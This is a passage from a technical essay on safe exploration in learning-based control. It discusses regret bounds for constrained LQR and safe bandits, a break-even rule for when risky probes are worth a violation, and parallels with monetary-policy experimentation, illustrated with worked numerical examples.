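$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t)+w(t),$$

and it has to respect its limits at every step while it learns them.

#### Noise and a small test signal

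*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) considers bounded disturbances $w$ and limits that must hold for all of them. The algorithm works in episodes, each about twice as long as the one before. At the start of an episode, the controller adds a small random signal to its inputs and tightens its limits to leave room for it. Later in the episode, it stops adding the signal and uses what it has learnt. It also moves gradually from one policy to the next, because a sudden switch between two safe policies can violate the limits.

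Li, Das and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the controller stays within its limits and its regret relative to the best safe linear feedback rule grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. The exponent comes from two losses. The controller explores for about $T^{2/3}$ steps, and each of these steps adds a fixed amount of regret. The error of its estimate then falls to about $T^{-1/3}$, and it needs an additional safety margin of that size in each of the $T$ steps, which adds another $T^{2/3}$ of regret. For a million steps, ignoring constants, each loss is about 10,000. The best possible rate without constraints is $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000.

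#### A constraint that makes the data more informative

The extra loss is not always necessary. Schiffer and Janson (2024) found in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that, in systems with one state and one input, obeying the constraint can provide what they call "free exploration".

Data from a fixed feedback rule $u=-kx$ cannot separate the effect of the state, $a$, from the effect of the input, $b$. A limit on the expected next state can force the controller to depart from the rule. Suppose $a=b=1$ and $k=0.5$, and the expected next state must stay between −1 and 1. At a state of 1, the rule gives an input of −0.5, which satisfies the limit. At a state of 3, the rule would give −1.5 and an expected next state of 1.5, so the controller has to apply −2 instead. The ratio of input to state changes from −1/2 to −2/3, so the controller can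 estimate $a$ and $b$ separately without any test signal.

Schiffer and Janson prove regret of about $\sqrt T$ when the noise is strong enough to push the state regularly into the region where the constraint takes effect, and about $T^{2/3}$ without this condition. In the second part of the same work, Schiffer and Janson (2025) remove the condition for controllers that follow a linear rule and correct it only where it would break the limit. The constraint speeds up learning if it often changes the controller's input, and if it rarely does, the problem is almost unconstrained and ordinary methods already achieve $\sqrt T$.

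Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, obtained the $\sqrt T$ rate for systems with many states and inputs. Their algorithm computes an optimistic policy, which is optimal under favourable assumptions about the dynamics. It then mixes this with a known safe policy, using as much of the optimistic policy as the remaining uncertainty allows.

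These rates hold under different definitions of safety. Hutchinson and colleagues limit the probability of violating each constraint at each step, whereas Saligrama limits the probability of any violation in the whole run. Schiffer and Janson limit the expected next state, so noise may still carry the actual state past the limit. The benchmarks also differ, so a lower exponent in one paper does not always mean a better controller.

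### Whether safe operation keeps producing information

Unlike Saligrama's lower bounds, these results assume that safe operation never stops being informative. In the linear-quadratic problems, the noise moves the state in every direction. Li, Das and colleagues and Hutchinson and colleagues both assume this explicitly. All of these papers also assume that the controller knows a starting policy that satisfies the limits with room to spare. This room is available again at every step because the effects of earlier inputs fade in a stable system, so a test signal at one step does not rule out another a thousand steps later.

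The thermal device's headroom never recovers. Randomly varying the commands would not help, since every command that produces a useful reading also heats a worn device. The constraints affect only how quickly the controller learns if we assume persistent information, but without that assumption they can prevent it from learning enough.

#### Restoring the flow of information

Small changes to the thermal device move it from one group to the other. Suppose it cools, regaining 0.1 units of headroom per round up to its initial level. The evidence that the controller can safely collect in $T$ rounds then rises from 1 nat to $1 + 0.05\,T$ nats. It reaches the 13.8 nats required for commitment after about 256 rounds, roughly a quarter of the run, and the controller can switch to full power for the rest. In a run of 10,000 rounds, commitment requires 18.4 nats, which the controller would collect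 in less than 4% of the time.

A different sensor can have the same effect without any cooling. If the controller can read the remaining headroom directly, with a noise variance of 1, it can apply one full command, which leaves a worn device with a headroom of 1 and a healthy one with 2, and then wait. Each new reading provides half a nat of information, so 28 readings are enough, and they use no more headroom. Both calculations use Saligrama's formulas. His numerical studies of cooling and sensors also evaluate these formulas directly instead of simulating a controller. A designer whose controller can't learn safely may therefore gain more from a better sensor than from a better algorithm.

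#### Checking a new system

Saligrama also shows how to calculate the precommitment information for some linear systems with Gaussian noise. If safety limits a weighted sum of squared inputs, the most informative plan uses the whole margin on the input that provides the most information per unit of margin. Suppose the thermal device had a second input that provided half as much information as the first for the same command but used only a tenth of the margin. It would provide five times as much information per unit of margin, so the controller could collect 5 nats instead of 1. If some input provided information without using any margin, the controller could collect unlimited information.

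This check can prove that safe learning will fail, but not that it will succeed. A controller may have enough margin for a test that rules out ice or one that rules out snow, but not for both. It may also identify the context and find that no safe route leads to the better way of operating. The calculation leaves out random disturbances to the state, and Saligrama leaves open the general case in which evidence grows without limit but more slowly than the number of steps. The lower bound also need not apply if the operator allows a limited total number of violations, because the controller can then use some of them to learn.

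## When caution is worth its cost in performance

An operator who tolerates a few violations can let the controller learn from them, but then has to decide when the knowledge is worth the risk. In the two-grip example, the operator can calculate this by comparing what each choice loses. A car that always drives slowly gives up the extra reward it could earn on good grip, while a car that probes loses one round's reward and may slide if the grip is poor.

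### A break-even rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the context is benign (here, good grip) and $T$ the number of rounds left. In a benign context, a controller informed of the context gets $g$ more reward per round than a cautious one. A probe reduces reward by $c$, reveals the context perfectly, and causes a violation with probability $\varepsilon$ if the context is bad. The operator treats each violation as a reward loss of $\lambda$.

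After a probe, the controller gains $g$ in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds if the context is benign and returns to caution if it is not. Probing therefore beats permanent caution when

$$p\,(T-1)\,g \;>\; c+\lambda\,(1-p)\,\varepsilon .$$

In the two-grip example, $g$ and $c$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The smallest number of rounds for which the probe pays is:

| Probability of good grip | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=100$ | $\lambda=1{,}000$ |
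|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 30 | 192 | 1,812 |

The probe is less worthwhile when good grip is unlikely, because a gain is less likely and a slide is more likely. With $\lambda = 100$, the probe needs 5 rounds to be worthwhile if nine roads in ten have good grip, but 192 if only one in ten does.

An operator who does not want to choose a slide penalty $\lambda$ can solve the rule for the value of $\lambda$ that makes its two sides equal. With ten rounds left and $p = 0.9$, that value is 355, so refusing the probe makes sense only if a slide is worse than losing the reward from 355 rounds of slow driving. With $p = 0.1$ and 100 rounds left, the value is about 49.

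The rule compares the probe only with slow driving. With $p = 0.9$ and ten rounds, driving fast immediately is best if the penalty for a slide is below 22.5, the point at which the tree-search planner's values for fast driving and the probe were equal. Probing is best for penalties between 22.5 and 355, and driving slowly in every round is best above 355.

### Noise, change and violations that end the task

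#### Noisy probes

Suppose a road with poor grip passes the test with probability $\alpha$ and a road with good grip fails it with probability $\beta$. After a wrong pass, the car drives fast for one round, slides, loses $\ell$ units of reward compared with slow driving, and then slows down for good. The rule becomes

$$p(1-\beta)(T-1)g \;>\; c+(1-p)\big[\lambda\varepsilon+\alpha(\lambda+\ell)\big].$$

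With $\lambda = 100$, $\ell = 1$ and both error rates at 10%, the break-even point rises from 5 rounds to 6 if $p$ is 0.9, and from 192 to 314 if $p$ is 0.1. When only 10% of roads have good grip, half of the roads that pass the test have poor grip, so wrong passes cause large losses.

A second test, run only on roads that passed the first, reduces this loss. With independent errors and $p = 0.1$, a car that drives fast only after two passes breaks even after 273 rounds instead of 314. The second test adds little risk because 90% of the roads with poor grip have already failed the first.

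#### Changing contexts

If the grip changes every $L$ rounds and the car knows when, for example because it turns onto another road, the result of a probe is useful only until the next change, so $L$ replaces $T$ in the rule. With $p = 0.1$, $\lambda = 100$ and a change every 100 rounds, permanent caution is better than probing even if the car drives for a million rounds. With $p = 0.9$ and a change every ten rounds, a car that probes after each change gains 5.1 units more per ten rounds than a cautious car, after subtracting the penalty for slides. A car that learnt the grip without probing would gain 9.

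Changes without notice are worse, because the car may be driving fast when the grip deteriorates. Suppose that after every round there is a 1% chance of a change, which leads to good grip with probability 0.1. A car driving fast on good grip then has a 0.9% risk of a slide in the next round. At $\lambda = 100$, this risk lowers the expected return by about 0.91 per round, almost as much as the car gains by driving fast. Discovering good grip therefore gains only about 9 in total, however long the run, while the probe loses 19 on average and finds good grip one time in ten, so probing is never worthwhile.

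#### Violations that end the task

If a slide wrecks the car, its price is the reward the car could still have earned. Let $r$ be the reward per round of cautious driving. The price is then $(T-1)r$, and the rule becomes

$$(T-1)\big[p\,g-(1-p)\,\varepsilon\,r\big] \;>\; c .$$

A longer run now raises both the benefit of the probe and the loss from a slide, so the probe may not be worthwhile however long the run is. In the example, the expression in brackets is positive only if $p$ exceeds one sixth. With $p = 0.1$, the probe is never worthwhile, although it was worthwhile from 192 rounds when the loss from a slide was fixed at 100.

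#### Violations without a price

If no reward can compensate for a violation, $\lambda$ is infinite and the rule allows only probes that are safe in every plausible context. An operator who instead caps the probability of a violation has to check separately that the probe stays under the cap and that its expected gain $p(T-1)g$ exceeds $c$. Dual-gatekeeper's exploration budget does not include the second check.

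### What it costs to avoid every violation

In many systems, the controller learns from every input and must decide how far below an uncertain limit to operate. For example, a machine might run at load $u$ and earn $u$ per round. Its expected wear per round is $\theta u$, which must not exceed 1. The controller does not know $\theta$ and measures wear with noise of standard deviation 1. The true $\theta$ is 1, so the best load is also 1.

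This is a small example of a safe linear bandit, a repeated choice among options in which reward and cost depend linearly on the option and the cost must stay under a limit. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual methods for safe bandits as first expanding a set of safe options and then trying to limit regret.

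After $n$ rounds near the best load, the estimate of $\theta$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose the controller adds $\kappa$ standard errors to its estimate before it sets the load. It then loses about $\kappa/\sqrt n$ of reward in that round, which adds up to $200\kappa$ over 10,000 rounds. A wider margin also reduces the total wear above the limit:

| Margin in standard errors | Reward lost | Total wear above the limit | Reward lost per further unit of wear avoided |
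|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | |
| 1 | 200 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.08 | 123 |

The controller gives up the most reward to avoid the last few violations. Allowing up to 17 units of excess wear would let it recover 400 of the 600 units of reward it loses with the widest margin. Part of this gain comes from better data, because a higher load is also a stronger test. No margin rules out violations completely, because the noise is unbounded.

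If each unit of excess wear reduces the reward by $\lambda$ units, the best margin lets the load exceed the limit in one round out of $\lambda$. The margin is then 1.3 standard errors for $\lambda = 10$, 2.3 for $\lambda = 100$ and 3.1 for $\lambda = 1{,}000$, so a hundredfold increase in $\lambda$ increases the reward lost to caution only 2.4 times. The loss also grows only as $\sqrt T$, so with a margin of 3 standard errors its share of the total reward falls from 6% over 10,000 rounds to 0.6% over a million. Caution loses relatively little reward here because the machine measures its wear in every round, whereas the slow car gets no information about the grip.

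#### Violations that accumulate slowly

Some algorithms use no safety margin. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) applies posterior sampling to constrained Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm draws one model at random from the posterior, computes the best policy that meets the limits in that model, and follows it for a while before drawing again. An overly optimistic draw can lead to constraint violations, but the resulting data make such draws rarer.

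Provodin and colleagues prove that the regret and the excess over each limit grow no faster than about $HS\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of rounds, and $H$ a bound on the expected time to get from one state to another. The average excess per round therefore approaches zero. The algorithm needs to know only that a safe policy with some slack exists, not which policy it is.

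These guarantees have several weaknesses for a system that must not cause harm while it learns. If no policy meets the limits in the sampled model, the algorithm chooses its actions uniformly at random. The proof limits this phase to a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt T$, which is about a thousand in a run of a million, ignoring constants. With ten states, four actions and $H = 10$, the bound on excess cost over a million rounds is about 780,000 even without its constant factor, while the largest possible total is a million. In experiments, however, the algorithm outperformed existing ones on three benchmarks.

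The definition of the excess is also a problem. It adds up the amounts by which individual rounds exceed the limit, without subtracting anything for rounds below it. If the limit is 0.5 and the best policy has a cost of 0 in half of the rounds and 1 in the other half, its excess still grows in proportion to $T$. The bound can therefore hold in general only if rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. A car could then slide today and still meet the limit by driving very carefully tomorrow.

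#### A fixed number of violations

Castellano and colleagues show that total exposure to harm can stay bounded no matter how long the learner runs. They consider a set of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability. The learner tries machines at random and permanently discards any that cause damage. It never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage at most once. If an unsafe machine causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ on each use, the learner uses it $1/\mu_a$ times on average before discarding it.

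Suppose three of ten machines are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The learner uses unsafe machines at most 112 times on average and suffers at most three damaging events, whether the run lasts ten thousand rounds or a billion. It finds all three in at most 1,270 rounds on average. Most of the exposure comes from the machine with the lowest damage probability.

The bound is possible because the learner only has to decide whether a machine ever causes damage, and one damaging event is enough to show that it does. Finding the machine with the highest reward, whereas, requires repeated comparisons, and regret in such problems grows without limit. If the operator accepts some probability of damage, say 10%, one event is no longer enough, and the learner has to use a sequential test, which continues until the data are clear enough to decide. Distinguishing a machine exactly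 at the 10% limit from one at 5%, with at most a 5% chance of discarding the safer one, takes about 145 uses and 15 damaging events.

Castellano and colleagues extend the idea to sequential problems, where damage may occur some time after the action that caused it. In simulations, learning which actions were unsafe also seemed to speed up learning the task. But their learner starts without a model of the system, so they consider some unsafe events unavoidable during training. If an operator can tolerate one violation per unsafe option, learning is worthwhile under the break-even calculation in any sufficiently long run, but a bound on the number of damaging events is little help when a single one ends the run.

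### Economists on caution and experiment

Central banks face a similar choice because they do not know exactly how strongly unemployment affects inflation. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* (Wieland, 1998) traces the case for caution to William Brainard's 1967 analysis. In Wieland's model, the cautious policy uses the same formula as the cautious controller for the tank. If the estimated effect is $t$ times its standard error and the bank cares only about inflation, the policy aims to close a fraction $t^2/(1+t^2)$ of the gap between inflation and its target. This is 86% for $t = 2.5$ and 69% for $t = 1.5$.

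In one of Wieland's examples, inflation is one point above target and the central bank is very uncertain about its effect on inflation. Under the certainty-equivalent policy, the bank raises interest rates by 4 points and expects to reach the target within a year. Under the cautious policy, it raises them by about 2 points, and inflation returns to the target over four years.

Caution also slows learning, so economists have asked how much a central bank should experiment. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, considered a system with one unknown coefficient and concluded that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty about it is large. Wieland's 1998 calculations support this. The optimal policy was more aggressive than the cautious one, but usually less aggressive than the certainty-equivalent one. When uncertainty was very high ($t$ of about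 1.5) and inflation was close to target, however, the optimal response was stronger than even the certainty-equivalent one. When inflation was far from target, the bank had less reason to experiment, because even a cautious response moved unemployment enough to be informative.

Wieland found less experimentation when the bank discounted the future more heavily, with a factor of 0.75 per year instead of 0.95. The break-even rule gives the same result. In a run without a fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ replaces $T-1$ with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 for a factor of 0.95 and 3 for 0.75. With $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 100$, the expected gain from a probe is 17.1 for a factor of 0.95 and 2.7 for 0.75. The cost is 3, so the controller should probe only with the factor of 0.95.

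#### Actions that teach nothing

Wieland, in *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, found substantial experimentation over a much wider range of beliefs when two coefficients were unknown. In his simple example, an agent chooses $x$ to bring the outcome $y$ to zero, but does not know whether $y = 4 - x$ or $y = x - 1$, plus noise. The right choice is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent who considers both equally likely and looks only one period ahead chooses 2.5, halfway between them. The expected outcome is then 1.5 under either relationship, so the agent learns nothing and misses the target by 1.5 on average in every period.

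If the agent chooses 4 once, its expected squared error rises by 2.25 in that period. At that choice, the two relationships predict outcomes three standard deviations apart, so a single observation lowers the expected squared error in the next period from 2.25 to about 0.44. The total reduction in error exceeds the initial increase within three periods.

In one simulation with two unknown coefficients, an agent that learnt only passively kept its control variable near 1.4 for almost 40 periods, although the right value was 4, and its outcomes missed the target by about 2.6 on average. The optimal policy avoided this bias after a few experiments that made outcomes only slightly more variable. This simulated path was chosen to illustrate the problem, but Wieland reports that passive learning frequently caused persistent errors. *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* (Wieland,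 1999) applies the same idea to conditions after German reunification. In its simulations, separating learning from control could cause a lasting upward bias in money growth and inflation, and optimal learning made this bias less likely.

Slow driving has the same flaw as choosing 2.5, because the result is the same whether grip is good or poor. A probe's value depends more on whether the possible dynamics would produce different results than on the amount of uncertainty alone.

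#### Shocks that do the experimenting

Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, compared a policymaker who deliberately experiments with one who learns without experimenting. Both policymakers consider two models of the economy, only one of which lets them reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. With both models fitted to US data up to the early 1960s, they found that deliberate experiments brought only small benefits, because random shocks to the economy were large enough to provide the information anyway.

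Svensson and Williams (2007), in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty*, note that the optimal policy typically includes some experimentation. The benefit of experimenting can still be small, since a policy can be optimal without being much better than the next best one. The size of the benefit depends on whether ordinary disturbances take the system to states where the competing models make different predictions. Shocks to inflation do this for a central bank, but wind gusts rarely do it for a car whose grip is uncertain.

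### Cheaper sources of information

The break-even rule also gives the value of a sensor that reveals the grip before the first round without risk. Compared with probing, the sensor avoids the lost reward $c$ and the expected penalty for a slide, and it lets the car drive fast one round earlier on good grip. At $\lambda = 100$, the gain is 3.9 units per road if $p = 0.9$ and 19.1 if $p = 0.1$, so the sensor is most valuable when probing is least attractive. Reading the thermal device's headroom directly had a similar effect.

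#### Smaller and staged tests

A gentler test can screen out the worst contexts before a stronger one. Suppose the car first brakes moderately, which causes a slide with probability 0.05 on roads with poor grip and identifies three quarters of them. It then applies the full probe only on roads it has not identified as having poor grip. The expected number of slides on a road with poor grip falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, the break-even point falls from 192 rounds to 106. With $p = 0.9$ it rises from 5 to 6, because the extra round of testing reduces performance more than the slides it prevents would.

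Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues study a related financial problem in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*. An investor can gradually put money into a project of unknown value but cannot take it out, and learns faster as the investment grows. The paper shows that, under some conditions on how quickly learning speeds up, the optimal strategy is to invest step by step as the evidence improves. Using up safety margin is closely analogous, since a controller often cannot recover it.

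Staging helps only if the gentle test is informative, which light braking is not.

#### Simulated tests and shared results

A simulation cannot measure the grip of the real road because it contains only the grip its designer chose. It can show which manoeuvre best distinguishes good grip from poor grip, and how often that manoeuvre would cause a slide at each level of grip. This helps the operator choose a test with a lower $\varepsilon$ and a lower error rate, but the car still has to perform the test on the road. If the simulator models tyres badly, its estimate of the risk may also be wrong.

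A real test on one system can inform others in the same context. If 100 cars use the same road and one probes it and shares the result, the expected gain is 100 times as large while the risk stays the same. With $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, the break-even point falls from 192 rounds to 3. Sharing works only if the other cars are in the same context, because a heavier car or one with worn tyres may slide where the test car did not.

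#### Recoverable states

A failed test does less harm if the system can recover. Suppose a slide would normally end the run, but the car tests its brakes next to a wide gravel run-off area, where a slide sets the car back by only five rounds of slow driving. With $p = 0.1$, a probe that would otherwise never be worthwhile becomes worthwhile over a horizon of 21 rounds or more. The operator can often create such conditions by choosing where and when to test.

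The gravel run-off still does not meet the condition in Saligrama's theorem for the braking vehicle, because the theorem covers only safe tests. The run-off lets the car repeat the test, but the test itself can violate the safety constraint.

### Refusing every probing violation

If the penalty for a violation is finite, the break-even rule allows a probe when the benefit lasts long enough or enough users share it. Suppose a slide has a penalty of a million units of reward and $p = 0.1$. The probe then breaks even after about 1.8 million rounds, or after 182 rounds per car for a fleet of 10,000 cars on the same road. Each additional car makes it easier to justify exposing one driver to the risk, although that driver gets only a ten-thousandth of the fleet's benefit. This is a good reason to reject the rule when a probe puts people in danger without their consent.

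A ban also doesn't depend on the controller's own estimates. The rule uses $p$ and $\varepsilon$, which the controller typically calculates from the same model that the probe is meant to correct. With $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 100$, probing appears worthwhile from 24 rounds. But if the probability of a slide on poor grip is actually 1 instead of 0.2, the break-even point is 104 rounds, and probing in a 50-round run is a mistake. An inspector can see whether a probe caused a violation, but usually can't verify the probabilities used to justify the probe.

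The strongest argument against banning probing violations is that cautious operation can cause violations too, so a ban can increase the total. Suppose slow driving on poor grip still causes a slide once in 1,000 rounds on average, and a driver who knows the grip is poor can prevent these slides by fitting snow chains. On a road with poor grip, a car that never probes will have an average of $0.001\,T$ slides in $T$ rounds. The probe causes 0.2 slides on average and prevents the later ones, so from 202 rounds on, probing reduces the expected total and is worthwhile even if the extra speed on good grip is given no value.

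A ban that allows no risk blocks other actions as well as probing. With Gaussian noise, any finite set of readings is possible on either good or poor grip, so the evidence never completely rules out either one. If no risk is permitted, the controller can never choose an action that would be unsafe on poor grip, even after a million readings suggesting good grip. Operators who rely on measurements therefore already accept some risk, and a ban on probing needs a stated risk limit.

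The safety argument for probing is much weaker when caution carries almost no risk. If slow driving on poor grip caused a slide only once in 100,000 rounds, the probe would need about 20,000 rounds to prevent more slides than it caused. On a trip of a few hundred rounds, refusing the probe would be safer, but the car would drive more slowly than necessary on roads that turned out to have good grip.
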